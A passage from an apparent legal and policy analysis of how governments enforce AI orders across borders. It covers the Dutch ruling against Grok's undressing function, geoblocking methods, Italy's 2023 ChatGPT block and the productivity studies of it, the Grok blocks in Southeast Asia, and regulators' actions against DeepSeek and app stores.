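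The day after the ruling, Offlimits (2026) argued that xAI may no longer offer the undressing function anywhere, because Grok does not check where victims live. It had made the same argument on the day of the ruling, saying that X would in effect have to turn the function off worldwide because X cannot distinguish Dutch residents from other people (Brandstätter, 2026, *X's Grok ordered to halt non-consensual 'nudified' images involving Dutch residents*).

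Offlimits had asked the judge to ban undressing anyone without consent, "in any event" where the person lived in the Netherlands. The judge left out "in any event" and banned only the undressing of Dutch residents, so Offlimits slightly overstates the result when it says it won all its claims. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) also describes a ban on undressing Dutch residents and does not mention a worldwide effect.

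In practice, though, Offlimits is probably right. In theory, xAI could ask for proof of consent before undressing anyone in a picture, which would satisfy the order for people in every country. It could also try to recognise Dutch residents by their faces, but that would require a database of millions of faces, and collecting one would create a new GDPR problem. Turning the function off for all pictures of real people is much simpler. The order therefore gives xAI a strong reason to change what users in Chicago can do, even though the judge did not claim power over them.

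The orders about X itself could have even wider effects. If Grok keeps undressing Dutch residents, the orders prohibit X Corp from offering Grok within X, which X Corp runs in most of the world, including the United States. XIUC, which runs X throughout the European Economic Area and the UK, faces its own ban, which the judge did not expressly limit to the Netherlands. Read literally, the orders would then remove Grok from X everywhere, although people could still use Grok through its own website and app. A US court would be unlikely to help enforce that result against X Corp.

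Offlimits's lawyer, Otto Volgenant, defended the order's global impact by arguing that undressing people without their explicit consent is not allowed anywhere. Countries differ, however, on whether the company that makes the tool must prevent it, even if most people would agree that it is wrong. Minnesota passed a law that stops website operators and software developers from letting users create nudified images, but a US appeals court blocked it in October after xAI sued (The Jakarta Post, *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). An American judge could therefore condemn a user who made a fake nude image of a classmate and still reject a Dutch order against xAI.

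Other victims may try the same approach. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the British MP Jess Asato is seeking an order requiring xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. A safeguard for one named person is easier to limit than one for a whole country, because xAI could reject requests that include her name or face.

### Appeal and compliance

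The defendants had four weeks to appeal, the usual period for a Dutch *kort geding*. An appeal would not have suspended the ban, because the judge made it enforceable immediately. When journalists asked xAI's Dutch lawyer for comment on the day of the ruling, the lawyer referred them to xAI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026). No appeal or public statement of compliance appears to have been reported. This does not prove much, because the judge ordered the companies to confirm to Offlimits in writing that they had complied and how, but did not require them to publish the letters.

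Even if Grok stopped undressing people in pictures, the Dutch order might not be the reason. The defendants' lawyers told Offlimits that xAI had applied its safeguards for pictures of real people worldwide since at least 20 January, two months before the judgment. By that date, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and there had been an international outcry. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) described the investigation as still unresolved in early December, the week an EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect.

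The test on 9 March shows that the safeguards were incomplete, but xAI had chosen to apply them everywhere before any Dutch judge ordered it to. That choice was a commercial spillover, in which a company changes its product abroad for its own reasons, without a foreign law requiring it to.

### When a developer applies one country's rule everywhere

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this kind of spillover the *Brussels effect* when it comes from EU rules. She argues that companies tend to follow a single regulator worldwide under five conditions:

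- The regulator's market is too large for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the expertise and power to enforce its rules.
- It is willing to set strict rules.
- The rules concern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies cannot cheaply make one version for that market and another for everyone else.

The EU meets the first four conditions fairly well for AI, though the Commission has little experience enforcing the AI Act. Whether it meets the fifth depends on the order.

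A withdrawal order fails the fifth condition. If the Commission ordered the invented company to withdraw its main model from the EU, the company could block users there and leave everyone else's service unchanged. Separating the two groups would cost very little because the company already estimates users' locations. Withdrawing the model everywhere would lose it €32 billion a year in sales outside the EU, which no sensible company would give up to comply with an order that covered only the EU.

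A safety change made in training, however, can require separate models for different regions. Suppose the Commission requires the company to remove dangerous biological knowledge from its model, and the only reliable way is to filter the training data and train the model again. The company would then have to test, update and run one set of weights for Europe and another for the rest of the world, and repeat part of that work for each new model.

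Some invented numbers show how the company might choose. The company makes €2 billion a year in profit on €8 billion of EU sales. The new training run costs €300 million, and keeping a separate European version costs another €500 million a year. If the company uses the changed model everywhere, it loses 1% of its sales outside the EU, or €320 million, because some customers prefer rival models without the restriction. For simplicity, the table counts those lost sales as lost profit and covers only one year.

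| Choice | Cost of the change | Further cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the EU | None | €2 billion in lost profit | €2 billion |
| Keep a separate EU version | €300 million | €500 million | €800 million |
| Use the changed model everywhere | €300 million | €320 million | €620 million |

The company would use the changed model everywhere. But if the change drove away more than about 1.6% of its sales outside the EU, a separate European version would be cheaper. If the order came instead from a country where the company had only a hundredth of its EU sales, it would earn just €20 million a year there and would probably leave.

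Many safety measures fall between these two cases. A filter that checks users' requests before they reach the model can be on in Italy and off in Canada. Training a finished model further to refuse certain requests costs more, because it produces a second set of weights that must be tested separately. In a 2022 report on the Brussels effect and AI, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected companies to be more likely to keep a single product when a rule affects an early stage of development, because splitting the product early means duplicating more of the later work.

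A company may apply a rule everywhere even when it could easily make separate versions, as xAI did with Grok. Some of xAI's safeguards were filters that rejected certain requests, and it could presumably have used them only in some countries. But xAI had little to gain from letting users elsewhere keep making undressed images of strangers, and it risked more lawsuits and public anger. In the table's terms, the cost of using the change everywhere was close to zero or even negative.

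Commercial spillover can therefore change a model for people the order does not cover, but the change lasts only as long as it suits the company. If a US rival started winning customers because its model had fewer restrictions, the invented company could go back to the old weights for Americans and keep the changed ones for Europeans. The Commission would have no clear legal basis for objecting.

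## Having the developer block users by location

A US developer can geoblock a hosted model in one country by refusing users who appear to be there. How many people the block stops depends on how the developer works out where its users are.

### Signals of a user's location

The internet address is the cheapest signal, and a developer that wants to be stricter can add other checks:

| Signal | Cost | Who gets through |
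|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Almost nothing | Anyone with a VPN |
| Country of the payment card | Little, for users who already pay | Free users, and people with a foreign card |
| Phone number | A text message per user, and the loss of people who won't give a number | People with a foreign or rented number |
| Company registration | Staff time to search registers and trace owners | Foreign subsidiaries, and firms that buy through another company |
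| Identity document | A fee and a delay for each user, and sensitive data to protect | People who borrow an account, and residents with a foreign passport |

Combining signals catches more people. Someone in Milan who uses a VPN and pays with an Italian card would pass an IP address check but fail a card check. However, the combination also blocks more people who should have access, such as an Italian student in Boston who still uses her card from home.

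Identity checks are the hardest to fool and the most unpleasant for users. OpenAI had to consider them in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wanted it to verify users' ages. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI's options included Italy's public digital identity system, credit card checks and age estimation by AI. OpenAI chose the company Yoti, which would check an identity document against a photograph or estimate the user's age from a selfie, with an error of 1.79 years. A location check would need the document, because a selfie can't show where somebody lives. Even a passport proves nationality rather than residence.

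A state that orders a block might not require the strictest location checks. If the EU courts applied the "seriously discourage" standard from the French Google case to AI models, checking only IP addresses might not be enough, but the developer would probably not have to check every user's passport.

### Apps, business customers and cloud resale

In its own app, a developer deals directly with the user and can apply any of these checks. It knows much less about the people who use its model through an API. Suppose a travel agency in Texas builds a booking assistant on the invented company's model and offers it to customers in Portugal. The requests reach the company from the agency's servers in Texas, and the agency pays the bill, so the company can't tell from either that the users are in Portugal. The company would have to require the agency by contract to block users in Portugal, and then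 either trust the agency to comply or audit it.

If a European company buys Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon has the customer's billing details and is better placed than Anthropic to refuse the sale. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so a block that covered only its own app and API could miss a large share of business use.

### Blocking one function instead of the whole model

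A developer can also leave the model available and block only one of its functions in certain places. In January 2026, after the outcry over sexualised images, X announced both worldwide and local limits on Grok. In a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW, X said it had stopped the Grok account, for all users, from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The UK was one of them, according to TechSpot (2026).

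This wording lets xAI decide which countries' laws forbid the images. A government that disagrees with xAI's reading of its law would still have to issue an order.

Blocking one function lets the many users who never wanted it keep using the rest of the service, but it is harder to do well than blocking the whole service. The developer has to recognise both the user's location and the forbidden request. If it identified each correctly 90% of the time, and the errors were unrelated, it would stop only 81% of forbidden requests. It must also block every route to the function. TechSpot reports that an earlier restriction on Grok's image editing stopped only free users who asked in public replies, and that the feature was still available on the desktop site and through a long press in the app.

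The January limits had similar gaps. The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit images through a button on the picture, and staff at The Verge edited an image of Elon Musk to show him in a bikini. X's statement also did not mention Grok's separate website. These tests concerned editing, which X had said it was restricting for everyone, so the reporters did not need to disguise their location, and better geoblocking would not have fixed the problem. Better geoblocking also could not satisfy the Amsterdam judgment, which depends on where the person in the picture lives.

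### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's case against OpenAI in 2023 is the best-documented example of a developer blocking a whole country in response to an order. On 20 March, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses and some payment card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation and quickly widened it. It suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about this use of their data, gave out false information about them and did not check users' ages.

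On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. In response, OpenAI itself blocked users there, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recounts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

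Blocking users in Italy only partly addressed an order about data. The block stopped OpenAI from collecting new conversations from those users, but information about Italians was already in the training data. A user in Madrid could still ask ChatGPT about a politician in Rome and get a false answer.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. Seven were due by 30 April, and OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met them:

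- It published an explanation of how it used personal data in training, and linked to its privacy policy where people would see it before signing up.
- It gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data or asking for its deletion, and let users opt out of having their conversations used for training.
- It named "legitimate interest", one of the legal grounds in the GDPR, as its basis for training on personal data.
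- It asked new users for their date of birth, refused those under 13, and required those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed.

The Garante had also wanted people to be able to correct false statements about themselves. OpenAI replied that it was still researching this, and that in the meantime people could send a request by email or through the form.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned the same day, about four weeks after the block began. All the changes OpenAI listed concerned notices, forms and the sign-up process, and none required it to retrain the model, which helps explain why the block was so short. Some of the changes also applied outside Italy. The Garante had asked for a way for people connecting from Italy to object, and OpenAI offered its form to users across Europe.

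The Garante had less success enforcing the conditions that fell due after ChatGPT's return. OpenAI was supposed to agree with the Garante on the content of a public information campaign by 15 May. Instead, it arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought newspaper advertisements, and the Garante complained that OpenAI had not consulted it. The Garante could have restored the ban but never did.

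In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly over the campaign, and ordered a new six-month one. The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the case should have moved to Ireland. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads cross-border cases, and Ireland's authority had already recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that office in February 2024. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

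The judgment does not undermine the 2023 order, because OpenAI had no recognised EU office at the time and any national authority could act. Today such an order against OpenAI would normally have to come from the Irish authority. The GDPR still lets other authorities take urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months.

### What the studies of the Italian block found

Economists used Italy's sudden loss of ChatGPT to measure what people had been doing with it. They compared the change in Italians' work with the change over the same days in countries that kept access, and attributed the difference to the block.

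The best-known figure, a fall of about 50% in Italian programmers' output, refers only to the chance that a user published a finished version of a program on a given day. It comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points on the first two business days of the block, compared with a daily average of about 2.4%. Broader measures of output showed no significant change, and releases recovered within days.

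The two economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and measured the four working days from 3 to 6 April against the same weekdays a week earlier. They found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their code. Experienced users resolved fewer of the bug reports and requests that make up routine work. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of 2023 often gave beginners code with faults they could not recognise, though they concede that ChatGPT may simply have distracted beginners.

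A later study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite for beginners. It compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over sixteen weeks, including all four weeks of the block. During the block, productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% overall and by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts. More experienced groups showed no significant change.

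The 2025 study is a better guide to a block that lasts for weeks because it covers a longer period, but the two studies conflict even about the first week. Bonabi and colleagues found a drop of about 8%, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. One possible reason is that the 2025 study counted how much people did, while the 2024 study mainly recorded whether they did anything on a given day. Neither measured the loss of all AI help, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy.

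Both teams also looked into evasion. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose 52 points, on an index from 0 to 100, on the first working day of the block. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's address, rose roughly 9% over the week. These figures show that people were looking for ways around the block, but they don't measure how many succeeded.

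Bonabi and colleagues argue that evasion barely affected their results, because the first week alone gave similar estimates and few people would have had a VPN by then. The jump in searches on the first working day makes it doubtful that so few had one. Still, evasion would have made the block's effect look smaller, so it cannot explain why they found an effect.

Evidence from finance also suggests that many people did stop. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text to compare financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same companies. The Italian analysts used AI less during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts. They had professional reasons to get around the block, but Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. A geoblock may therefore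 reduce use more at work than at home.

### When US developers refuse to serve China

In China, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve users, so an order from the Cyberspace Administration of China to withdraw ChatGPT would stop almost no official service. Threatening either company with the loss of the Chinese market would also have little effect, because both have already given it up.

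The developers' own restrictions are in some ways broader than a Chinese order would be. Anthropic complained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from places such as China kept getting access through subsidiaries abroad. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that Anthropic therefore began refusing any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those regions. The rule also covers customers who buy through cloud providers, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore would pass checks on its internet address and bank card, so Anthropic has to find out who owns it.

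People in China still use US models. Some connect through VPNs, and others buy from unofficial resellers, which hold accounts with a developer and sell access to people the developer would refuse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced such resellers through the published code of academic papers. Starting from two major AI conferences in 2024, the study found 92 projects that used commercial models through an API, 21 of which used an unofficial reseller. A wider search found 17 resellers in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers, and four of the 17 had closed by the end of the study.

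Some of the resellers' customers do not get the model they pay for. The researchers tested 24 model offerings from three of the resellers with questions designed to reveal which model was answering, and 11 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when accessed through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Some of the apparent leakage may therefore be cheaper models sold under a famous model's name. The study covers researchers who publish their code, so it doesn't measure how much Chinese companies or the general public use US models.

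Zhang and colleagues conclude that the resellers break both the developers' terms and Chinese rules on AI services. The developers can close the accounts that resellers use, but a Chinese authority that wanted to end this use would have to act against the resellers and the connections, since the US developer already prohibits it.

### If nine users in ten stop

Suppose the Commission orders the invented company to withdraw its main model from the EU. If the company blocks European internet addresses and 90% of its 20 million EU users stop using the model, two million people would still be using it through VPNs. The 90% is an assumption, because none of the Italian studies measured how many people gave up.

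If the European customers who got around the block kept paying the average of €400 a year, the company would receive €800 million that it could record as Swiss or American sales. It would have lost far more than that to the block, but it would also have a reason not to check too closely who its new Swiss customers were. The Commission could address this by specifying the checks in its order, for instance by requiring the company to refuse European payment cards as well as European addresses.

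The block would most reduce harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, the collection of personal conversations, or children seeing unsuitable answers. With 90% fewer users, these harms might fall by about 90%. They would fall by less if the heaviest users were the most likely to get a VPN, which seems plausible. If the two million remaining users had accounted for 30% of all conversations before the block, the number of conversations would fall by only 70%.

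The reduction is worth much less when one determined person can do the damage. Imagine that 200 of the 20 million users want to break into a hospital's network with the model's help, and that each has a 1% chance of succeeding within a year. If *n* people try and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*:

| Attackers who still have access | Chance of at least one successful attack in a year |
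|---|---|
| 200 (no block) | 87% |
| 100 (half give up) | 63% |
| 20 (90% give up) | 18% |

The outcome in the last row would be a real improvement, but it depends on attackers giving up as readily as casual users. Somebody planning to hack a hospital probably already knows how to use a VPN, so the middle row may be closer to the truth, or even too hopeful. The table also leaves out attackers who were never in the EU, whom a European geoblock does not affect.

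## Acting through internet providers, app stores, cloud hosts and business customers

If the invented company ignored an order, or took months to answer it, the ordering state could instead give orders to companies in its own territory. Internet providers carry the model's traffic, app stores distribute its app, cloud companies run and resell it, and businesses build it into their own products. The state doesn't need permission from the United States to give these companies orders, but its own law must give it the power to do so.

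### How an internet provider blocks a chatbot

When somebody types in a chatbot's web address, their device first looks up the matching numerical address in a directory called a DNS server. The internet provider usually runs that server, so the easiest way to block the chatbot is to make the server return no address or a false one. A user can get around this in a minute by switching to another DNS server, such as Google's public one. The provider can also drop all traffic to the numerical address. That is harder to avoid without a VPN, but many websites share addresses, so it may cut off sites unrelated to the order.

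Neither method can block just one function of a site. The connection is encrypted, so the internet provider can usually see which site a customer visits but not what the customer asks for there. If the chatbot is part of a larger site, the provider has to block the whole site or leave the chatbot accessible.

### The Grok blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, first wrote to the companies, sending X Corp and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January 2026 that demanded effective safeguards against illegal images. In its replies of 7 and 9 January, X Corp relied mainly on users reporting bad content, according to Newswav's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok AI in Malaysia* (2026). *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) reports that the regulator called this insufficient to prevent harm.

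Indonesia was the first to block Grok, on Saturday 10 January, and Malaysia followed on the Sunday. The Philippines joined them on 16 January.

| Country | Blocked | Law cited | What X or xAI promised | Access restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, on prohibited content in online services | Stronger technical protection, limits on some features, stricter enforcement of its policies, a procedure for incidents | Conditionally, announced 31 January |
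| Malaysia | 11 January | Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, on misuse of networks | Additional preventive and security measures | 23 January |
| Philippines | 16 January | Cybercrime Prevention Act | No image or content manipulation that could produce deepfakes, and no pornographic material at all | 21 January |

Indonesia had the most developed procedure. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) traces the order to Article 9 of the 2020 regulation, which makes providers responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems. The regulation also sets out how a blocked service regains access, which the Constitutional Court of Indonesia calls "normalization". In the Philippines, the technology ministry asked the telecoms regulator to cut access within 24 hours, according to SunStar's *DICT blocks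 AI Chatbot 'Grok' over sexually explicit deepfakes*, and the regulator did so.

BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* found that Philippine internet providers had cut off Grok's own website and platform, but Grok still worked inside X. It also kept answering on X in Indonesia and Malaysia despite the blocks there. The Grok account posted that Malaysia's DNS block was easy to get around with a VPN or a different DNS setting. To remove Grok from X, where many of the images had spread, internet providers would have had to block X itself, which none of the three governments ordered.

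Malaysia, the Philippines and Indonesia restored access to Grok mostly in return for promises. Malaysia lifted its block two days after meeting X's representatives, once X had confirmed that the measures were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). A Philippine official said his agency had checked xAI's safeguards and was satisfied, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia was the most cautious of the three, and its ministry said it would keep testing what X Corp had promised in its letter and would cut access again if it found violations, according to Carmona's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026).

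The Philippines seems to have obtained the broadest promise. Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) quotes a statement from the country's cybercrime agency that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation". Taken literally, that would have ended all picture editing for Filipinos, including harmless edits. Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026) describes the promise as a change to suit the local market. None of the three governments appears to have published a standard by which outsiders could judge whether the company kept its promise.

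### Whether the blocks changed xAI's behaviour

The timing suggests that the blocks had some effect. Before them, Malaysia's notices had produced little more than a reference to reporting tools. On 14 January, three days after the second block, X announced its worldwide limits on editing pictures of real people.

But X was under pressure in much bigger markets the same week. On 12 January the UK's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could end in a fine of 10% of X's qualifying global revenue or a court order blocking the site (Ng and Tarigan, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026). The EU, France and India were also looking into Grok. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores (TechNave, *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok in Malaysia*, 2026). California's attorney general had opened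 an investigation of xAI before X announced its limits (LexisNexis, *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash*, 2026).

Losing access to the American app stores would have hurt X far more than losing Grok's website in Malaysia, especially since Malaysians could still use Grok through X. The two blocks alone are therefore unlikely to have produced a worldwide change. They probably added to the alarm, since no country had blocked Grok before.

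The Philippine case separates the two effects better. That block came two days after the worldwide limits, so it can't have caused them. Within five days, xAI had contacted the government and promised to go further than those limits. A block by a medium-sized country can evidently get a local commitment from a developer. It is much more doubtful that a block makes the model safer, because Grok still undressed a man in the Dutch test of 9 March, after all three governments had restored access.

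### European powers to order a block

In the UK, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers, search engines and payment companies to restrict a service that keeps breaking the Online Safety Act. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can ask a court to restrict access to a service temporarily, normally for four weeks at a time, but only if the service is causing serious harm through a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The EU power applies only to intermediary services, such as social networks, and a stand-alone chatbot may not be one.

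No regulator had used either power when Bennett (2026) examined them in January in *Why Europe Could Block X Over Grok Scandal But Probably Won't*. Bennett, who used to work at Ofcom, expected the courts to reject a block on X. The EU's Court of Justice requires a block to be strictly targeted so that it doesn't affect people who use a site lawfully. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey for blocking a whole Google publishing service because of one illegal site on it. Bennett also doubted a block would work, noting that daily VPN users in the UK had jumped to 1.5 million after the country introduced age checks.

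Blocking a chatbot's own website is easier to justify than blocking X, because it doesn't silence millions of people's posts. But most uses of a chatbot are also lawful, so a court would probably ask why the developer couldn't turn off the dangerous function instead.

The AI Act adds little here for models, because Article 93 applies only to the provider. But a chatbot is also an AI system, and the EU's general regulation on market surveillance lets authorities order restrictions on access to a website when a product on it poses a serious risk and nothing else works. The AI Office has the same powers over developers' own chatbots, so it could probably order such restrictions too. That would be a new use of the power, which was written mainly for unsafe goods sold online.

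### Italy's order against DeepSeek

An authority can also find that it has no power over internet providers, as Italy's Garante did with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. DeepSeek had no company in the EU.

The Garante asked DeepSeek on 28 January what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The order, Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), records that the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still worked in Italy and existing users could still log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was plainly serving Italians and ordered it to stop processing their data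 immediately.

OpenAI blocked Italian users under a similar order in 2023, but DeepSeek did not. According to Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, the Garante wrote to an association of internet providers about the violation about a month later. The Garante did not ask the providers to block DeepSeek, because no Italian law allowed it to demand blocking for a breach of data protection rules. Italy did have blocking laws for illegal betting and pirated football. The association said it was open to discussion but blocked nothing.

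The ban was still formally in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a study from early 2026. Meanwhile, DeepSeek had begun adapting to European rules. It added European terms to its privacy policy in February 2025 and had appointed an EU representative by late May. It also made commitments to a different Italian regulator, the competition authority, which had complained that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about false answers. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* reports that the authority accepted the commitments on 16 December 2025. They include permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window (Italian Competition Authority, 2026), so DeepSeek was improving its service for Italians while still formally banned from processing their data.

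### Removing an app from the stores

Regulators can reach app stores more easily than they can reach a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco. Apple and Google control nearly all of the app store market outside China, both have companies in Europe, and they can remove an app from one country's store while leaving it in the others. Removal stops new downloads and usually stops updates, but copies already on people's phones keep working, and so does the website.

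South Korea got the best result against DeepSeek. Its privacy regulator, the PIPC, emailed DeepSeek questions on 31 January 2025 and soon found that the app was passing users' data to other companies. This included sending the text of their prompts to a firm connected with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. At the PIPC's request, DeepSeek removed the app from the Korean stores on 15 February. The removal affected only new downloads, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended*. The PIPC advised people who already had the app or used the website not to enter personal information.

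Over the next ten weeks, DeepSeek made these changes, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*:

- It let users refuse to have their prompts used for training.
- It published a Korean privacy policy and appointed a local representative.
- It introduced an age check, because its own terms barred children under 14 but nothing had stopped them from signing up.
- It blocked further transfers of prompts to the ByteDance-linked firm.

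The PIPC also told DeepSeek to delete the data it had already transferred. DeepSeek returned to the app stores on 28 April. The study reports that DeepSeek accepted the regulator's recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. The PIPC planned to inspect DeepSeek at least twice a year.

The study attributes the difference from Italy partly to the PIPC's reputation for tough enforcement. The remedies were also easy to carry out, since DeepSeek didn't have to retrain its model. Because DeepSeek withdrew the app itself, the case doesn't show whether South Korea could have made Apple and Google remove it.

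On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to bring its transfers of Germans' data to China into line with the GDPR, stop them, or withdraw its app from the German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June, she used Article 16 of the DSA to report the app as illegal content to the Irish companies that run the two stores (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

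Anyone can send such a notice. The platform has to review it but doesn't have to remove anything. However, if the content turns out to be illegal, a platform that knew about it and left it up can lose its protection from liability. Apple and Google both refused to remove DeepSeek. The Berlin data protection commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, announced a complaint through the stores' internal appeal process, with out-of-court dispute settlement as a possible next step. The app was still in the German stores in early 2026.

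The legal scholar Theodore Christakis thinks Berlin used the wrong tool. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his argument that a notice makes Apple and Google judge a complicated data protection dispute that an authority or a court should decide. He would use the DSA only against companies that have no EU base and refuse to cooperate, and then through a binding order under Article 9, which the platform could challenge in court. He also doubts Berlin's legal claim, because European guidelines say that a foreign company collecting data directly from users isn't making a "transfer" under the GDPR. This gave the stores a respectable reason to refuse. A binding order would have made them comply or go to court, though Berlin would then have had to defend its reading of the law.

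DeepSeek's downloads grew by 960% worldwide in the nine months after it released its R1 model, and Microsoft researchers put its market share at 89% in China and 43% in Russia. Its share in the West is low, which the study partly attributes to all these measures, but most Western users already had ChatGPT or another American chatbot. Measuring the effect of the orders would require comparing Italy with similar countries that issued none, which the study doesn't do.

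### China's filters, store removals and penalties

China routinely uses internet providers, app stores and local businesses together against American models. State-owned carriers run its international links, and filters on those links send false DNS answers, drop traffic to listed addresses and cut connections whose opening message contains the name of a banned site. Switching to a foreign DNS server, which was enough to get around Malaysia's block, therefore doesn't help. A VPN can help, but companies need government approval to sell VPN access, and the filters also try to detect VPN traffic.

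Apple closed another route in August 2023, shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect, when it removed from its Chinese app store more than 100 apps that offered ChatGPT or something similar. It told developers that their apps lacked the necessary permits and included content that was illegal in China. Apple makes most of its iPhones in China and sells a great many there, so it had much more to lose by defying Chinese law than by ignoring a notice from the Berlin data protection commissioner.

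The authorities also punish local companies that offer a foreign model to the public. In 2024 the internet regulator's office in Jiulongpo, a district of Chongqing, formally warned a local technology company that had used ChatGPT to offer an AI service without the required security assessment and filing, and ordered it to stop. Shanghai officials had earlier fined another company about 63,000 yuan, or roughly €8,000, for running a WeChat account that imitated an official ChatGPT service, though the penalty was for unfair competition. For a company whose whole business is reselling a foreign model, an order to stop matters much more than a fine this small.

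Big companies are even easier to persuade. According to press reports from February 2023, regulators told Tencent and Ant Group, which run China's largest payment and messaging apps, not to offer ChatGPT to their users. Neither company could risk its main business to offer a chatbot, whereas the mostly anonymous resellers that Zhang and colleagues found have no such business to lose.

### Cloud hosts and resellers

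If German authorities had the hypothetical company's Frankfurt servers shut down, the order would matter most to customers that aren't allowed to send their data abroad, since the company could serve everyone else from Virginia. For example, a hospital whose rules require it to keep patient records in the EU couldn't use the Virginia servers to process them.

An order to stop *selling* the model would have more effect. Amazon could end the Munich bank's contract for Claude without affecting other customers' contracts, and it has too much other business in Europe to ignore a valid order.

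It is hard to find a law that supports an order against a cloud company. The AI Act defines a distributor as a company that supplies an AI *system*, so a cloud company that merely resells access to a model doesn't seem to be one. If the Commission requested a withdrawal under Article 93, the developer would have to end its sales through Amazon. But if the developer refused, the Commission could not simply send the same request to Amazon. It could try the Digital Services Act, under which companies that host other people's illegal content are protected only until they know about it. But the claim that a model is illegal content is at least as doubtful as Berlin's claim about DeepSeek's app. A national court might be more useful, if local law let it ban anyone from helping to supply an unlawful service.

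The AI Act does cover an intermediary that counts as the model's provider, and Article 93 then applies to it directly. The Singapore firm with the translation app would count as the provider if the US developer had excluded the EU.

### Companies that build on the model

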